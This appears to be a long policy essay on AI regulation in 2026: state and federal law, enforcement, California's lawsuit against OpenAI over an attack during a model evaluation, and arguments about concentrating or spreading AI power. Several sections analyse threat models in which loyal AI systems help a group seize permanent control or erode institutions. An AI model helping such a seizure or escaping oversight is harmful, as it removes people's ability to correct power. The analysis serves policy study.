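Because Congress has left the regulation of frontier AI to the states, a federal law overriding state rules, known as preemption, could remove most of the rules that now exist. Technology companies argue that they need one standard instead of fifty. The trade group CCIA estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That figure depends on the group's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes.

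On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of the moratorium tried again that autumn through the defence bill, and 36 state attorneys general objected, according to *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General, 2025).

Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some broadband funding to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already displace conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these steps and the objection that neither a president nor an agency can displace state laws without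 Congress.

The federal government can influence state AI laws without winning in court. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued Colorado over its 2024 AI law, and in May 2026, before any ruling, the state replaced it with a weaker one based mainly on notices to the public. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from large developers. The White House called it "unfixable", and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then unseated a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote. Voters may have had other reasons to choose him, but White House opposition did not end his career.

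Congress again took up the question in June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill to override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). More than 200 state legislators signed a letter against it. In July the two introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after the midterms, Trahan proposed changing the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. She has not released the full text, and Obernolte has not agreed to the change.

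By early December 2026, the administration had discouraged some state laws, but no federal statute had overridden those in California, New York and Illinois. The new Congress is unlikely to pass an override that the states oppose, but it may also struggle to pass a strong federal law. Senate Democrats hold 56 seats, short of the 60 votes most bills need, and neither chamber has the two-thirds majority required to overcome a presidential veto.

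### Who can compel a developer to do something

The main instruments differ greatly in what they allow public authorities to do.

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | What it requires or allows | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Attorney general | Published safety frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports, with fines up to $1 million per violation | No public penalty |
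| New York RAISE Act | Attorney general | Safety protocols and incident reports, with fines up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | None, since it takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | State authorities | Incident reports, using the same definition as the other two | No public penalty |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | European Commission | Access to documents and models, risk reduction or withdrawal from the market, with fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No public fine or withdrawal |
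| White House accord | Nobody | Voluntary promises of internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Not applicable |

California's law is in force, and it gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Employees who expose dangers can sue over retaliation, which could help with detection because staff often see problems first. The law does not let the state forbid the training or release of a model. In September, Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) reported a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had released models without publishing risk assessments it had promised. That complaint may become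 the law's first test.

The European Commission has the strongest powers, including the power to take a model off the European market. Its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2026. However, the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the Hugging Face attack happened in that setting. The EU has also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. The main group moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products moved to August 2028.

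Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It might still have some effect, since a company that publicly promises to appoint an outside auditor and then refuses will face awkward questions. Consumer protection law might also treat such a broken promise as deceptive.

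California is already trying something similar. On 16 November, Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack and other incidents. He called the attack one of "80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law, which covers misleading statements about safety, and on the much older idea of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers a community. It does not rely on SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major developer has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered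 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The fines alone might matter little to OpenAI. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state has named two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both entities, the total would be $400,000. OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day on computing to review its agents' past behaviour. A court order on how OpenAI tests its models would affect the company far more than a $400,000 fine. The fines could be much larger if the court counted violations differently, for example by treating every misleading statement to a customer as a separate violation. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

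### Why law arrives late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that AI policymakers now face. A society can easily change a technology while it is new, but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. *Trust but Verify* describes a similar choice for legislators, who can either act early and entrench rules that don't work, or wait and leave people exposed to harm.

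Legislative procedure delays AI rules by years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. Some of its duties will now begin more than seven years after the proposal. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect about 18 months later. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, it would grow about elevenfold in those 18 months (5^1.5).

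Some rules remain useful despite this kind of growth. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it will cover more models as training runs grow. Definitions tend to become outdated faster than such thresholds. Legislators expected the main dangers to come from products that companies release, but Arnold and Llerena point out that the most capable models will often be ones that companies have not yet released. If those models speed up the companies' own research, the gap between what developers and governments know will grow.

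Freezing state AI laws is risky even for a short time. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a debate in December, Fiefia objected to a three-year federal override of state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, answered that inconsistent state rules would weigh most on smaller businesses. His point is fair for ordinary products sold across the country, but weaker for the frontier laws, which cover only a few very rich developers.

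### Public reaction, private decisions

Public institutions responded to the events of 2026. Within five months of the Hugging Face attack, a parliament had questioned a senior OpenAI executive in public, the company's home state had sued it, and American voters had elected legislators who wrote state AI laws to Congress. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome mandatory incident reporting. These institutions reacted much faster than the British Parliament did against the East India Company, and probably fast enough for harms that build up slowly or that people can repair.

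The argument that firms still make the key decisions is stronger, however, when a danger develops in days. Two weeks passed between the alert of 27 June and the main attack on Hugging Face. No legislature or court could have used that time, because none knew of the alert. Only OpenAI's staff could have stopped the evaluation. The company also decided when to tell Services Australia, what its outside reviewers would examine and when to resume training. Public authorities found out afterwards, and often only because OpenAI told them.

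Governments still have power over AI companies. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms, the federal government acted against it within days. Much of governments' weakness comes from legal powers that don't cover testing inside companies, or that officials haven't used. New laws and different officials can change that, which would be much harder if states had become too weak to act. Australia's government is considering AI safety legislation for 2027. A judge in San Francisco could grant the order that California wants, probably the first time a court would have told a frontier developer how to test its models.

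## How would the loss of that capacity end in catastrophe?

A court that takes two years to rule can still remedy repairable harm. The last two premises of the argument concern harm that nobody corrects, some of it catastrophic or irreversible. Researchers have described three ways such harm could occur. A small group could take control and keep it permanently. AI could weaken a society's institutions until they collapse under a shock they would once have survived. Or a danger from another source, such as a pandemic or a war, could arrive when people can no longer respond to it.

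*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse of civilisation that survivors can never reverse, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may be healthy and rich but have no way to regain influence over the future. Each needs its own evidence. A disaster that killed billions would not be extinction, and a society still in ruins after a century might yet recover. It is easier to argue that a global catastrophe could occur than that any of these outcomes could, because a global catastrophe need not be permanent.

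### Rule that nobody can end

Permanent rule would begin when a firm, a government or a partnership of the two gained control of the most capable AI. The group would use AI to replace the people it depends on, leaving nobody able to remove it. Its abuses and mistakes would continue until it chose to end them, and nobody could remove its successors either.

Past tyrants had no such protection. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 (68%) in coups. Popular uprisings overthrew 32, public pressure for democracy forced out 30, assassins killed 20 and foreign powers removed 16. Natural death also removes dictators, but it rarely ends their regimes. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found that the regime survived in 92% of the 79 cases between 1946 and 2014 in which a dictator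 died in office. Even so, successors sometimes change course. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, the new Soviet leaders announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners.

Stead and Hobbs explain how AI could weaken each of these checks. A head of state relies on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on him. He would need far fewer of them if loyal AI systems carried out his orders. Revolts often succeed because soldiers stop obeying. Romania's army changed sides on 22 December 1989, and Nicolae Ceaușescu fled the same day after 24 years in power. Autonomous weapons would not change sides unless someone had designed or hacked them to do so. A state whose lead in AI kept growing would have less to fear from foreign rivals. Even a ruler's death might change little if he had built his values into the systems that run the government.

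Svolik's figures suggest that preventing coups would prolong a ruler's time in power more than preventing any other kind of removal. Suppose, for illustration, that a ruler has a 6% chance each year of losing power in one of the ways Svolik counted. He would last about 17 years on average. If AI prevented coups alone, the yearly chance would fall to about 1.9% and his average time in power would rise to about 52 years. By then, most of the population would never have known another ruler, but the regime would still probably end eventually. To make it permanent, AI would have to block nearly every way of removing a ruler indefinitely.

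Loyal AI would also create new insiders, because somebody would have to train, check and repair the systems. A president who replaced his generals with a company's AI would depend on whoever controlled its training. AI might eventually do that work too, but the ruler would then have to trust that AI. Other countries are a further obstacle to a worldwide tyranny, because the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only a few months, and a country with nuclear weapons can deter an attacker that has better technology. A very long tyranny in one country therefore seems considerably more likely than a permanent one covering the world.

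### Damage that builds up until a shock

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has described a catastrophe that could happen without a tyrant. She calls this kind of risk "accumulative", as opposed to "decisive" risk, where one abrupt event such as an AI takeover causes the disaster. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises her scenario before criticising it. Kasirzadeh calls the scenario a "perfect storm" and abbreviates its parts to MISTER: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In her scenario, each harm is fairly modest by itself, but together they leave political and economic institutions less able to absorb trouble, until a series of failures begins that society cannot reverse.

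In one possible scenario, AI has replaced many of a country's office workers, so the government collects less income tax and has cut its emergency services. Fake recordings of politicians are so common that people have stopped believing real ones. The electricity grid, the main banks and most hospitals all run on one company's AI. A cyberattack on that company then cuts off power and payments for two weeks, and food runs short because shops cannot pay their suppliers. Officials broadcast instructions for rationing what is left, but many people assume the broadcast is fake. The country might have coped if it had had more public money, trusted officials or a second AI supplier.

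The grid, banks and hospitals in this example fail at the same time because they share a supplier, which is a common-mode failure. The food shortage is a cascade, because one failure causes another. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that several systems failing at once does not prove a cascade is under way. Concentration contributes most directly to common-mode failure because it makes more institutions depend on each supplier.

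A common-mode failure occurred on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Nearly all of them were working again within about ten days. The damage was temporary partly because enough people still knew how to undo it.

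The claim that severe damage would lead to permanent collapse has much less support. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population within a few years, yet most of its kingdoms, towns and churches survived. West Germany and Japan rebuilt within a generation of 1945, although they had American help, and a worldwide collapse might leave nobody able to help. Anyone who argues that a collapse would be permanent has to explain why the survivors could never rebuild, even slowly.

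Other researchers share Kasirzadeh's way of thinking about AI. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), Kasirzadeh among them, reviewed 86 academic works. They sorted the large-scale risks in those works into 13 categories, including concentrated power and irreversible social change, and concluded that such risks tend to accumulate rather than arrive suddenly. They described what researchers worry about but did not judge how plausible the worries are.

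### A danger that nobody stops

A society can also suffer a catastrophe while its institutions are still in place, if they respond badly to a danger that began elsewhere. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes how AI could make this more likely. The paper predates ChatGPT and mainly concerns recommendation algorithms, surveillance and cyberattacks, so its argument does not depend on AI becoming much more capable.

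In one account, social media algorithms that maximise engagement favour content that makes people angry. The public becomes more polarised and less well informed, and elected representatives become less willing to compromise. Technology companies may also gain more power to lobby against rules they dislike. Laws that would have prepared the country for a major danger then fail to pass. When the danger arrives, the government reacts late and many people distrust its instructions.

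A pandemic is their clearest example, because quarantines, masks and vaccines work only if large numbers of people cooperate. Some evidence supports this link. In a 2022 article in *The Lancet*, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared Covid infections in 177 countries and territories and found fewer where people trusted their government and one another more. If trust caused the difference, raising it everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 13% of the world's infections (trust in government) or 40% (trust in other people). But trusting societies differ from others in many ways, and distrust has many causes that predate AI.

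Nuclear war fits the argument less well. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen connect it mainly to rivalry between states, which could lead to an AI arms race and, at worst, a first strike. Powerful firms and a weakened public have little to do with that rivalry. An organised public can press governments to step back, however, which is a closer connection to the argument. Campaigns against radioactive fallout in the 1950s and early 1960s helped bring about the 1963 treaty in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to test nuclear weapons only underground.

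The same firms could both build unsafe AI and weaken society's response to it. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen fear that competing developers will get used to cutting corners on safety and keep doing so when they build far more capable systems. Outsiders would have trouble stopping a dangerous project they could not see. In the summer of 2026, for example, only OpenAI's staff could have halted the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack.

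Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen leave AI's benefits almost entirely aside and do not try to estimate its overall effect. For instance, AI that sped up vaccine development might save more people in a pandemic than misinformation put at risk.

### How much correction is worth

The importance of correction is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that a dangerous error arises with probability h in any year, and that society corrects it in time with probability c. The yearly risk of catastrophe is then

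r = h(1 − c)

and the risk of at least one catastrophe in n years is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The table takes h to be 2%.

| Chance of correcting an error | Yearly risk | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% throughout | 0.2% | about 10% |
| 60% throughout | 0.8% | about 33% |
| 60% for five years, 90% for the other 45 | 0.8%, then 0.2% | about 12% |

When the chance of correction falls from 90% to 60%, the yearly risk quadruples, because the chance of failing to correct an error rises from 10% to 40%. A moderate decline can therefore greatly increase the risk for a society that corrects most of its errors. A decline that lasts only five years adds much less risk than a longer one, so it matters whether lost capacity can return.

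The calculation assumes that h and c stay constant, that one year's outcome does not affect the next, and that every uncorrected error is catastrophic. It also assumes that c can fall without changing h. If concentrating AI in fewer hands also made dangerous errors rarer, as some people argue, the drop in h could offset the drop in c. For example, with h at 0.5% and c at 60%, the yearly risk is again 0.2%.

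Nobody has measured h or c for AI, and having a regulator does not guarantee that c is high. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a person overseeing an AI system needs usable evidence, enough time to assess it, the authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. A public body needs the same things, but in 2026 the bodies responsible for AI often lacked the evidence until a company supplied it.

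### Whether each step makes the next more likely

The argument holds only if all five of its premises are true. If each had an independent 70% chance of being true, there would be about a 17% chance that they would all be true (0.7⁵).

These links are unlikely to be independent. Firms that states cannot check have more freedom to influence what the public learns, and a confused public is less likely to elect a government that will check them. Suppose the first link has a 70% chance of holding, and the next four have chances of 75%, 80%, 85% and 90% if the links before them hold. The chance that all five hold then rises to 32%. The final link may also be more likely than it first appears, because permanent rule, institutional collapse or an unstopped danger would be enough to complete it.

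But people who notice that they are losing influence may fight back, so that each step makes the next one harder. If the five steps have chances of 70%, 65%, 60%, 55% and 50%, the whole chain has a 7.5% chance. All of these percentages are invented, but they show that the chain can be more than four times as likely to reach its end if the loss of influence feeds on itself than if it provokes resistance.

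### Would people resist?

Jedlička thinks the gradual scenarios leave out resistance. He objects that in both Kasirzadeh's scenario and the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, the feedback loops always make matters worse. Real societies also have loops that slow harmful trends. Layoffs can strengthen unions, for example, and people who feel their freedom is being taken away often try to win it back.

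People also act on what they expect. If enough customers believe their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. A prediction about AI could instead prevent the outcome it describes by alarming people into acting. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such expectations become strong enough to redirect AI's development. That point could come before any of the technical breakthroughs that people worry about.

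Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States and might absorb job losses with less unrest, while the Chinese Communist Party could exert much tighter control over how companies use AI. Within a country, people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies could come into conflict with those AI has displaced. He expects such differences to lead to different outcomes across countries, some of them violent.

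Events in 2026 support him on one point, since towns, voters and AI companies' employees reacted before AI had done most of what they feared. His historical examples are less encouraging. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, faced thousands of soldiers and a new law that made machine-breaking punishable by death, and they failed to stop mechanisation. Farm labourers had more success in the Swing Riots, which began in 1830. They destroyed threshing machines, and the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines did not return on the old scale. In both cases employers still needed workers and the government still needed soldiers, which might not be true in a revolt against advanced AI.

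Jedlička concedes that resistance can backfire. A government that crushes a revolt may emerge stronger, which can delay change for decades or even settle a society's future permanently. He also warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing lessons only from cases that turned out well. Societies have adapted to earlier technologies, but they might not adapt to AI that thinks better than they do. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out.

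That last concession matters most, because people lose leverage as AI replaces them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI-assisted security forces could contain a late revolt. The critique therefore makes it look unlikely that people would lose power gradually and without resistance, but it leaves open who would win the conflict. A long conflict could also leave a country less able to deal with a pandemic or a dangerous AI system.

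### Why concentration is not enough by itself

Sienicki and Sienicki raise a more basic objection, that showing power is concentrated does not by itself establish that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow. They argue that anyone who claims it will must explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. They apply the same standard to spreading powerful AI widely, which they say is not automatically safe either.

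Critics are right that an argument that goes straight from Nvidia's market share to the end of democracy fails, because it doesn't explain how one would lead to the other. The full argument does offer an explanation, which is that states and citizens lose the ability to correct what powerful firms do. But it does not show that this is happening, and courts, towns and voters still had some success against technology companies in 2026.

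Sienicki and Sienicki also separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance of recovering from it. In simplified form,

permanent loss through catastrophe = p(1 − q)

where p is the chance that the catastrophe happens and q is the chance that people avoid a permanent loss if it does. Suppose p is 10% and q is 95%. The chance of permanent loss is 0.5%. The institutions that prevent disasters are often the same ones that organise recovery, so their decline could affect both numbers. If p doubled to 20% and q fell to 90%, the chance of permanent loss would quadruple to 2%. People could also lose their influence gradually and permanently without any such catastrophe, and Sienicki and Sienicki count that possibility separately.

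### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent survey to compare these dangers. It recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks, including "power centralization". It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and can then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 214 of the experts completed all three rounds.

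To rate a risk's severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Experts did this only for the risks they said they knew about, so at most 80 of the 272 rated power centralisation. They gave it an average of 3.47 out of 5, just behind dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks, which each scored 3.49.

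On average, these experts saw an 18% chance of a catastrophic outcome from power centralisation by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as before. This fell to 11% if both made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks of AI. Experts on competition between developers expected the same efforts to help more, cutting the chance of catastrophe from about 17% to 7%. One participant thought that concentrated power would be especially hard to reduce, because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to profit from it. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

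The averages hide sharp disagreement among experts over how many points to give the catastrophic level. Power centralisation was among the more disputed risks because it has no clear historical precedent. Experts may also have imagined different harms. One participant described AI companies growing rich enough to buy up land and other physical assets, and another described large firms driving start-ups out of business. The survey defined the risk to include both concentrated power and the unfair sharing of AI's benefits. Its catastrophic level includes more than a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion and "authoritarian lock-in", which Saeri and colleagues admit may not be equally bad. An expert who feared a very expensive wave of bankruptcies could therefore give the same rating as one who feared permanent dictatorship.

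The 18% is an average of what the surveyed experts believed, because there are no past cases of extreme AI-driven concentration from which to calculate a frequency. Its 95% confidence interval, from 12% to 25%, indicates how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, not how close their beliefs are to the truth. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried, and Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did.

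Treating the ratings as frequencies also leads to an implausible result. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If these were frequencies and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference because they did not ask about the combined chance and the outcomes are probably correlated. The ratings are more useful for comparing risks, though different groups of experts rated each one. Concentrated power ranks close to weapons and cyberattacks.

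## Would it be safer if power over AI were spread more widely?

Concentrated power and AI-assisted attacks seem to call for opposite remedies. Keeping a dangerous model away from terrorists means letting only a few organisations have it, and giving it to everybody to limit those organisations' power would also arm the terrorists.

### The case for fewer developers

Competition can lead developers to skimp on safety. A developer that tests a model for an extra month loses a month's revenue, and if a rival is two weeks behind, it also loses its lead. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this problem mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* and found that adding teams to a race can increase the danger of disaster, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. A small group can also reach agreement more easily, and only six companies had to agree to the White House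 accord.

The number of developers matters most when one mistake is enough to cause a disaster, because careful developers can't undo a careless one's release. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of releasing a disastrous model, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is about 14% with three developers (1 − 0.95³) and 79% with thirty.

A government can also inspect three companies more thoroughly than thirty, but only if it has the power to inspect them. There were only a few frontier developers in the summer of 2026, and officials still learned about the breaches mainly from the companies.

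### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, a philosopher, makes a more general argument for control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone can build an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. In the imagined world, governments could ban the research, but other scientists would rediscover the method, and no government could confiscate all the glass and metal. Even in his optimistic version, attackers destroy many cities and the survivors live under strict surveillance.

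Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from committing terrible crimes, and the world cannot reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Devastation means that at least 15% of the world's people die, or that world GDP falls by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

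Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people worldwide, would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. Halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because for some technologies a single attacker would be enough. Controlling the tools may be more effective. For example, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. Having a few AI developers monitor their customers would be a similar arrangement.

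This argument supports restricting who can use dangerous technology and having governments strong enough to enforce the restriction. It is not a reason for private firms to own the technology or to decide alone what to do with it. Bostrom also warns that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or special interest captured that government, it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He does not judge whether the protection a world government could provide would be worth that danger.

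The history of nuclear weapons gives some support to both sides. Only nine states have them, partly because of treaties, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. But an arms race between just two superpowers produced 70,000 warheads at its peak. Limiting a technology to a few owners may therefore not make them any more cautious.

### Who got the most capable cyber models

Anthropic restricted a model in this way in April 2026. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the company warned its Mythos model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities to distribute widely. Someone who finds a vulnerability can fix it or use it to break in.

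Anthropic chose who could use the first version, Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Fortune (2026) reported that the partners would use the model for defence and share what they learned with the rest of the industry.

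In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

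These criteria make sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible quickly, but they favour organisations that are already large. There is a good reason to include Amazon and Google, since their software runs much of the internet, but they also invest in Anthropic and supply it with compute. Anthropic, a private company, chose to give them months of access to a model that their smaller competitors could not buy.

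The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the beginning of June. Anthropic said that checking, disclosing and fixing them was now the slow part, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need access to the best cyber tools. About 200 had access, which is at most about one in a thousand of those that would need it. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so the restriction gave defenders only a head start.

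By November, security teams and life scientists could apply to use a newer version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Everyone else could use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit risky tasks.

### Ownership, access, authority and oversight

Arguments about concentration often run together four things that can each be concentrated or spread out:

- **Ownership:** who owns the model and the hardware it runs on.
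- **Access:** who can use the model, and how much. *Agentic Inequality* separates having an AI agent at all from how good the agents are and how many a person can run.
- **Authority:** who can decide to train, release or withdraw the model.
- **Oversight:** who can examine those decisions and demand an explanation.

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic shared authority over Mythos 5 while access to it was restricted. On 12 June the government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, fearing that people could get round the safeguards. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company complied by switching both models off for everyone. On 26 June the Commerce Department let it restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", on the ground that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

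| | Who had it for Mythos 5 in late June 2026 | Concentrated or spread out? |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Anthropic | Concentrated |
| Access | A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers | Concentrated |
| Authority to release | Anthropic and the Commerce Department, either of which could refuse | Shared |
| Oversight | Mainly the US government, though British officials and private testers had examined Fable 5's safeguards before its launch | Partly spread out |

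The opposite arrangement is more familiar. Around a billion people can use ChatGPT, but OpenAI decides what it will and won't do.

Sharing authority over AI releases can stop more dangerous models, but it can also block more safe ones. Suppose that a company and a government each wrongly approve 10% of dangerous models and wrongly reject 10% of safe ones, independently of each other. If both must approve a release, only 1% of dangerous models are released, but 19% of safe ones are blocked. Wrongly blocking a model that defenders need can be dangerous. The order of 12 June cut off everyone, including cyber defenders, for two weeks.

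The safety argument for concentrating power is strongest when the power is access to a few dangerous capabilities. It is much weaker for authority and oversight, because a second organisation that can veto a release or inspect a laboratory doesn't give attackers anything to use.

### The case for spreading AI more widely

Some harms require an organisation that nobody else can resist, and having more developers makes these harms less likely. Suppose a sole developer has a 5% chance of trying to seize permanent control. If there were three equally strong developers, each with the same 5% chance, and an attempt could succeed only if all three took part, the chance would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. This assumes that they decide independently, which they might not do if they share suppliers, investors and government customers.

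The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader case for dispersal in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will change society over decades. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. The change takes decades because a new method has to become a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign the buildings around production lines.

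If this is right, a better model would not suddenly give its developer decisive power. Hospitals, banks and armies would still have to adopt it, and could keep people in charge of important decisions. Rivals could also catch up, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread and rich companies and states can afford the training. Narayanan and Kapoor list concentrated power among the risks that matter most if AI is a normal technology, but they consider such risks unlikely to be existential.

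"AI as Normal Technology" favours resilience, the capacity to deal with harm when it comes, over *nonproliferation*, which limits who can get powerful AI. It accepts that governments could monitor a handful of developers more easily than many. But criminals ignore licences, and as training gets cheaper, enforcement has to become harsher to keep working. A society that relies on restriction is also badly prepared if someone leaks a model. When many systems depend on a few models, one flaw can affect them all at once, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if only a few companies have the best models, only their own researchers can study them in depth.

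Narayanan and Kapoor would place most defences at the points where attacks arrive. An email filter can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it, and companies that make DNA can screen orders, much as Bostrom proposed. For now, they also cautiously support promoting competition and open models. They are cautious because they accept that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one ever existed.

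Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of automated tools that search software for flaws in a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. These tools have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders had the same tools as attackers and knew their own systems better, so the tools became a standard part of defence. The American government also once restricted the export of encryption software, but that software later made online banking possible. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions were not painless. In the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

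### How the "normal technology" view fared in 2026

The prediction that AI would be adopted slowly has been fairly accurate for the wider economy, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread loss of jobs to AI. It has been less accurate inside AI laboratories, since OpenAI's researchers have taken up coding agents very quickly. If a developer gains a lead by automating its own research, slow adoption by hospitals and banks offers little protection against that lead.

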